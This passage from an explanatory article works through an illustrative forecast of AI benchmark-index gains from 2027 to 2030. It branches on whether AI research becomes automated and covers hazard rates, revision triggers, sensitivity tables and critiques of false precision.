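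Tadepalli also doubts the polls. A sevenfold speed-up would imply that Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best AI. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median respondent would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep using frontier models instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this implies a speed-up of about 1.3 times. The two companies may differ, and the survey understates AI's total contribution because GPT-5.2 is already a capable assistant. Still, people seem to give much lower estimates when they have to say what they would sacrifice.

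### Setting up a forecast for 2027 to 2030

The rest of the procedure needs a quantity that people will still be able to measure. Task length is a poor choice, since nobody could time people on the tasks that the trend implies for 2029. The ECI is better, because researchers can add harder benchmarks to it as AI systems master the old ones. In August, the AI Futures modellers put the index at 161 and its growth at 15 points a year.

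This forecast covers the rise in the best public model's score from 31 December 2026 to the end of each of the next four years. Forecasting the rise avoids the problem Cotra had with AI revenue, where the starting figure may have been wrong. The inputs below are illustrative unless they come from a named source.

The forecaster begins with the content horizon. A few years of data contain only three or four separate one-year forecasts, too few for a formal test. Recent data also fit growth of either 15 or 28.8 points a year, and these two trends differ by seven points after six months and 14 after a year. If the index typically departs from its yearly trend by four points, and the forecaster estimates that trend from three yearly changes, the standard error at one year is 4.6 points. The 14-point gap is three times that. It seems reasonable to rely on the old trend alone until the end of 2027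 at the latest.

The forecast needs branches beyond that date. One possible trigger for a branch is Anthropic's own threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", which requires that capabilities improve twice as fast as they did before AI contributed much, and that AI is plausibly the cause. But the index measures much the same thing, so a forecast that it will rise rapidly after this trigger would be partly true by definition. Cotra also thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold.

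OpenAI's survey question makes a better trigger. AI research counts as automated once the median researcher at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind would give up at least 90% of their team's headcount rather than go back to GPT-5.2. The evidence can be a published survey from a company or from an outside assessor such as METR. If no such survey appears, the forecaster can still score the index forecast, which doesn't depend on it.

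Kwa's median of mid-2032 implies a hazard rate of about 0.13 a year, and Halstead's adjusted forecast implies 0.27. Lifland and colleagues' view that a superhuman researcher will probably arrive in 2027 implies at least 0.65. These forecasts are for different milestones, none of which is the same as the trigger. The forecast here uses a rate of 0.3 a year, which gives a 26% chance of automation by the end of 2027 and a 59% chance by the end of 2029.

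A much lower rate would need a strong argument. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened and found that most forecasters, especially superforecasters, had predicted slower progress than occurred, while company leaders had been a little too optimistic. This was one period of unusually rapid progress, so it is better evidence for taking early dates seriously than for any particular number.

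### Forecasting each branch

If research isn't automated, the forecaster gives an 85% chance that the index keeps rising by 15 points a year and a 15% chance that a stall or deliberate slowdown halves that pace. Unlike the AI Futures forecasts, this one allows for governments or companies deliberately slowing AI progress.

If research is automated, the forecaster gives a 40% chance that the feedback fades and the index rises by 20 points a year. They give another 40% to a lasting increase to 45 points a year, which is between the two faster rates in Anthropic's data, and the remaining 20% to progress that compounds. For simplicity, the forecaster assumes that compounding progress also starts at 45 points a year, but a year after automation they stop estimating the size of the rise and count it as "above 100".

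That open category matters because a compounding model can produce almost any number, and the forecaster has no good basis for choosing between a rise of 110 points and one of 400. The category also covers scores too high for the index to measure.

Each branch also needs its own error range. With a yearly deviation of four points and three observed yearly changes, the formula from technology forecasting gives a standard error of 9.8 points after three years. Farmer and Lafond found squared errors about twice as large as that formula implies, so the forecaster multiplies the standard error by 1.4, to about 14. For the period after automation, the forecaster raises it by half, to 21, because the trend will be less familiar.

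Treating automation as happening in the middle of a year makes the calculation manageable. By the end of 2029, the branches look like this:

| Case | Probability | Central rise in the index |
|---|---|---|
| No automation, old trend continues | 35% | 45 points |
| No automation, stall or slowdown | 6% | 22 points |
| Automation, feedback fades | 24% | 48 to 58 points |
| Automation, faster pace lasts | 24% | 60 to 120 points |
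| Automation, progress compounds | 12% | 60 points in the first year, then above 100 |

The ranges reflect different dates of automation, and the probabilities add up to 101% because of rounding. Combining the branches, with their widths, gives a forecast for each year:

| End of | Chance of automation | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile | Chance of a rise above 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
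| 2027 | 26% | 5 | 16 | 30 | Under 1% |
| 2028 | 45% | 16 | 34 | 77 | 6% |
| 2029 | 59% | 27 | 56 | Above 100 | 21% |
| 2030 | 70% | 40 | 81 | Above 100 | 38% |

The median for 2027 is almost the same as the old trend's 15 points, so the branches hardly matter to someone who only needs a central figure for next year. They matter a great deal by 2029, when the chance of a rise above 100 points would be about 1 in 24,000 under the old trend alone with the same width.

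### When to revise it

The forecaster should set a revision date now, such as 30 June 2027, and say how the evidence will change the forecast. OpenAI's training record could help, if the company keeps publishing it. Suppose the forecaster thinks AI and a backlog are equally likely to explain the recent fall in loss, and would use a hazard rate of 0.45 if the cause is AI and 0.15 if it is a backlog. The average of these rates is the 0.3 used above.

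The chance that the loss is still falling steeply next June might be 80% if AI is responsible and 30% if the cause was a backlog. A continued steep fall would then raise the probability of the AI explanation from 50% to 73% and the hazard rate from 0.3 to 0.37. A return to the slower decline would lower the probability to 22% and the hazard rate to 0.22. Weighted by how likely each result is, the two revised rates average 0.3, the same as the current rate. If they didn't, the forecaster would have reason to change the rate today.

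A fixed revision date might come too late, so some events should trigger an earlier revision. One is a survey answer above 70%. Another is a rise of more than 15 points in six months, which has only about a 4% chance if the old trend continues. If none of this happens and the training record is uninformative, the chance of automation by the end of 2029 still falls from 59% to 53% by next June, because half a year will have passed without automation.

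The AI Futures Project said that another year of data should, on average, reduce the uncertainty about when the automated coder will arrive, but that signs of slower progress could increase it by spreading the probability over more distant years.

### The published statement

A short version for readers might say:

> *Illustrative forecast, 5 December 2026.* Between the end of 2026 and the end of 2029, the best public AI model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has an even chance of rising by more than 56 points. There is a 10% chance that it rises by less than 27 points and a 21% chance that it rises by more than 100. We don't estimate how far above 100 it might go. The forecast gives a 59% chance that AI research is automated by the end of 2029, as measured by a survey of researchers. The median rise is 77 points if that happens and 42 if it doesn't. The past trend is a reasonable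 guide only until the end of 2027. We will revise the forecast by 30 June 2027, or sooner if the index rises by more than 15 points in six months or the survey answer passes 70%.

The two conditional medians are worth reporting because the overall median of 56 falls between them, and someone who plans only for 56 points may be badly prepared in either case.

Readers should also be able to see how much depends on the hazard rate:

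| Hazard rate per year | Automation by end of 2029 | Median rise by end of 2029 | Chance of more than 100 by end of 2029 | Chance of more than 100 by end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 36% | 49 | 12% | 23% |
| 0.3 | 59% | 56 | 21% | 38% |
| 0.6 | 83% | 71 | 33% | 53% |

The halved rate is close to the rate Kwa's median implies, and the doubled rate is near the low end of the range implied by Lifland and colleagues' November forecast. Going from the halved rate to the doubled rate changes the median by 22 points and nearly triples the chance of a very large rise by 2029. People who disagree strongly about when AI research will be automated should therefore disagree more about the chance of extreme outcomes than about the median.

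The forecast is about as sensitive to what happens after automation as it is to the hazard rate. A sceptic might keep the hazard rate at 0.3 but give a 70% chance that the feedback fades, 20% that a faster pace lasts and 10% that progress compounds. The chance of a rise above 100 points by the end of 2029 then drops from 21% to 11%, slightly lower than if the hazard rate were halved. Better evidence about the strength of the feedback would be as useful here as better evidence about the date of automation, which debates about AI timelines often concentrate on.

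### Do such models add false precision?

One objection is that a calculation like this turns guesses into numbers that look like measurements. Genewein and colleagues warn that under exponential or hyperbolic growth, uncertainty expands so quickly that the mean or median may not be very useful for decisions. That is a good reason to publish the branches and the chance of extreme outcomes rather than a single date or score.

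Kwa built the smaller model partly because a complex one can be more sensitive to its assumptions, more likely to overfit and harder to understand. But using fewer parameters doesn't reduce the uncertainty in those that remain. Kwa spent about 15 hours on the model and doesn't put much weight on its exact dates, but thinks any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it.

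The AI Futures modellers respond to such doubts mainly by adjusting their results, publishing their inputs and checking their earlier predictions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measurable progress in 2025 had gone at about 65% of the pace in their *AI 2027* scenario, and they later raised the figure to about 75%. This comparison shows that their predictions were precise enough for the errors to be informative, but it doesn't test the most important part of the model, because little research was automated during that period.

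Another criticism is that the models may be precise about the wrong quantity. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared forecasts with data on how AI performs on real work inside OpenAI and Google. One extrapolation implied that, as of 1 September, the best AI systems could complete 26.7-hour tasks 80% of the time. Naam's central estimates were about 12 minutes from OpenAI's data and 9 minutes from Google's, so the extrapolation was 133 and 177 times higher, respectively. Naam also found that the gap was growing.

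Naam's comparison has weaknesses, some of which readers raised. Some real tasks may be impossible for anyone, and Anthropic, which has published less data, may be well ahead. But if the gap is even a tenth as large as Naam estimates, a rise in a benchmark index could greatly overstate how much research AI can take over. This is another reason to base the trigger on what researchers would give up rather than on the index. If the index rises by 60 points while the survey answer stays near 40%, the forecaster will know that benchmark gains haven't produced similar gains in research.

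Tadepalli raises a similar concern about the later stages. Even if AI automates AI research, progress in other fields may depend on data that are slow to collect, and METR's findings at Anthropic aren't evidence about that. The worked forecast doesn't estimate when AI will surpass experts in every field, and the 59% doesn't imply a date for it.

The chance of a very large rise by 2029 ranges from 12% to 33% across reasonable hazard rates, so the second digit of the 21% estimate means little. A forecaster could easily remove some of this precision by publishing "about one in five" and keeping the exact figure for scoring.
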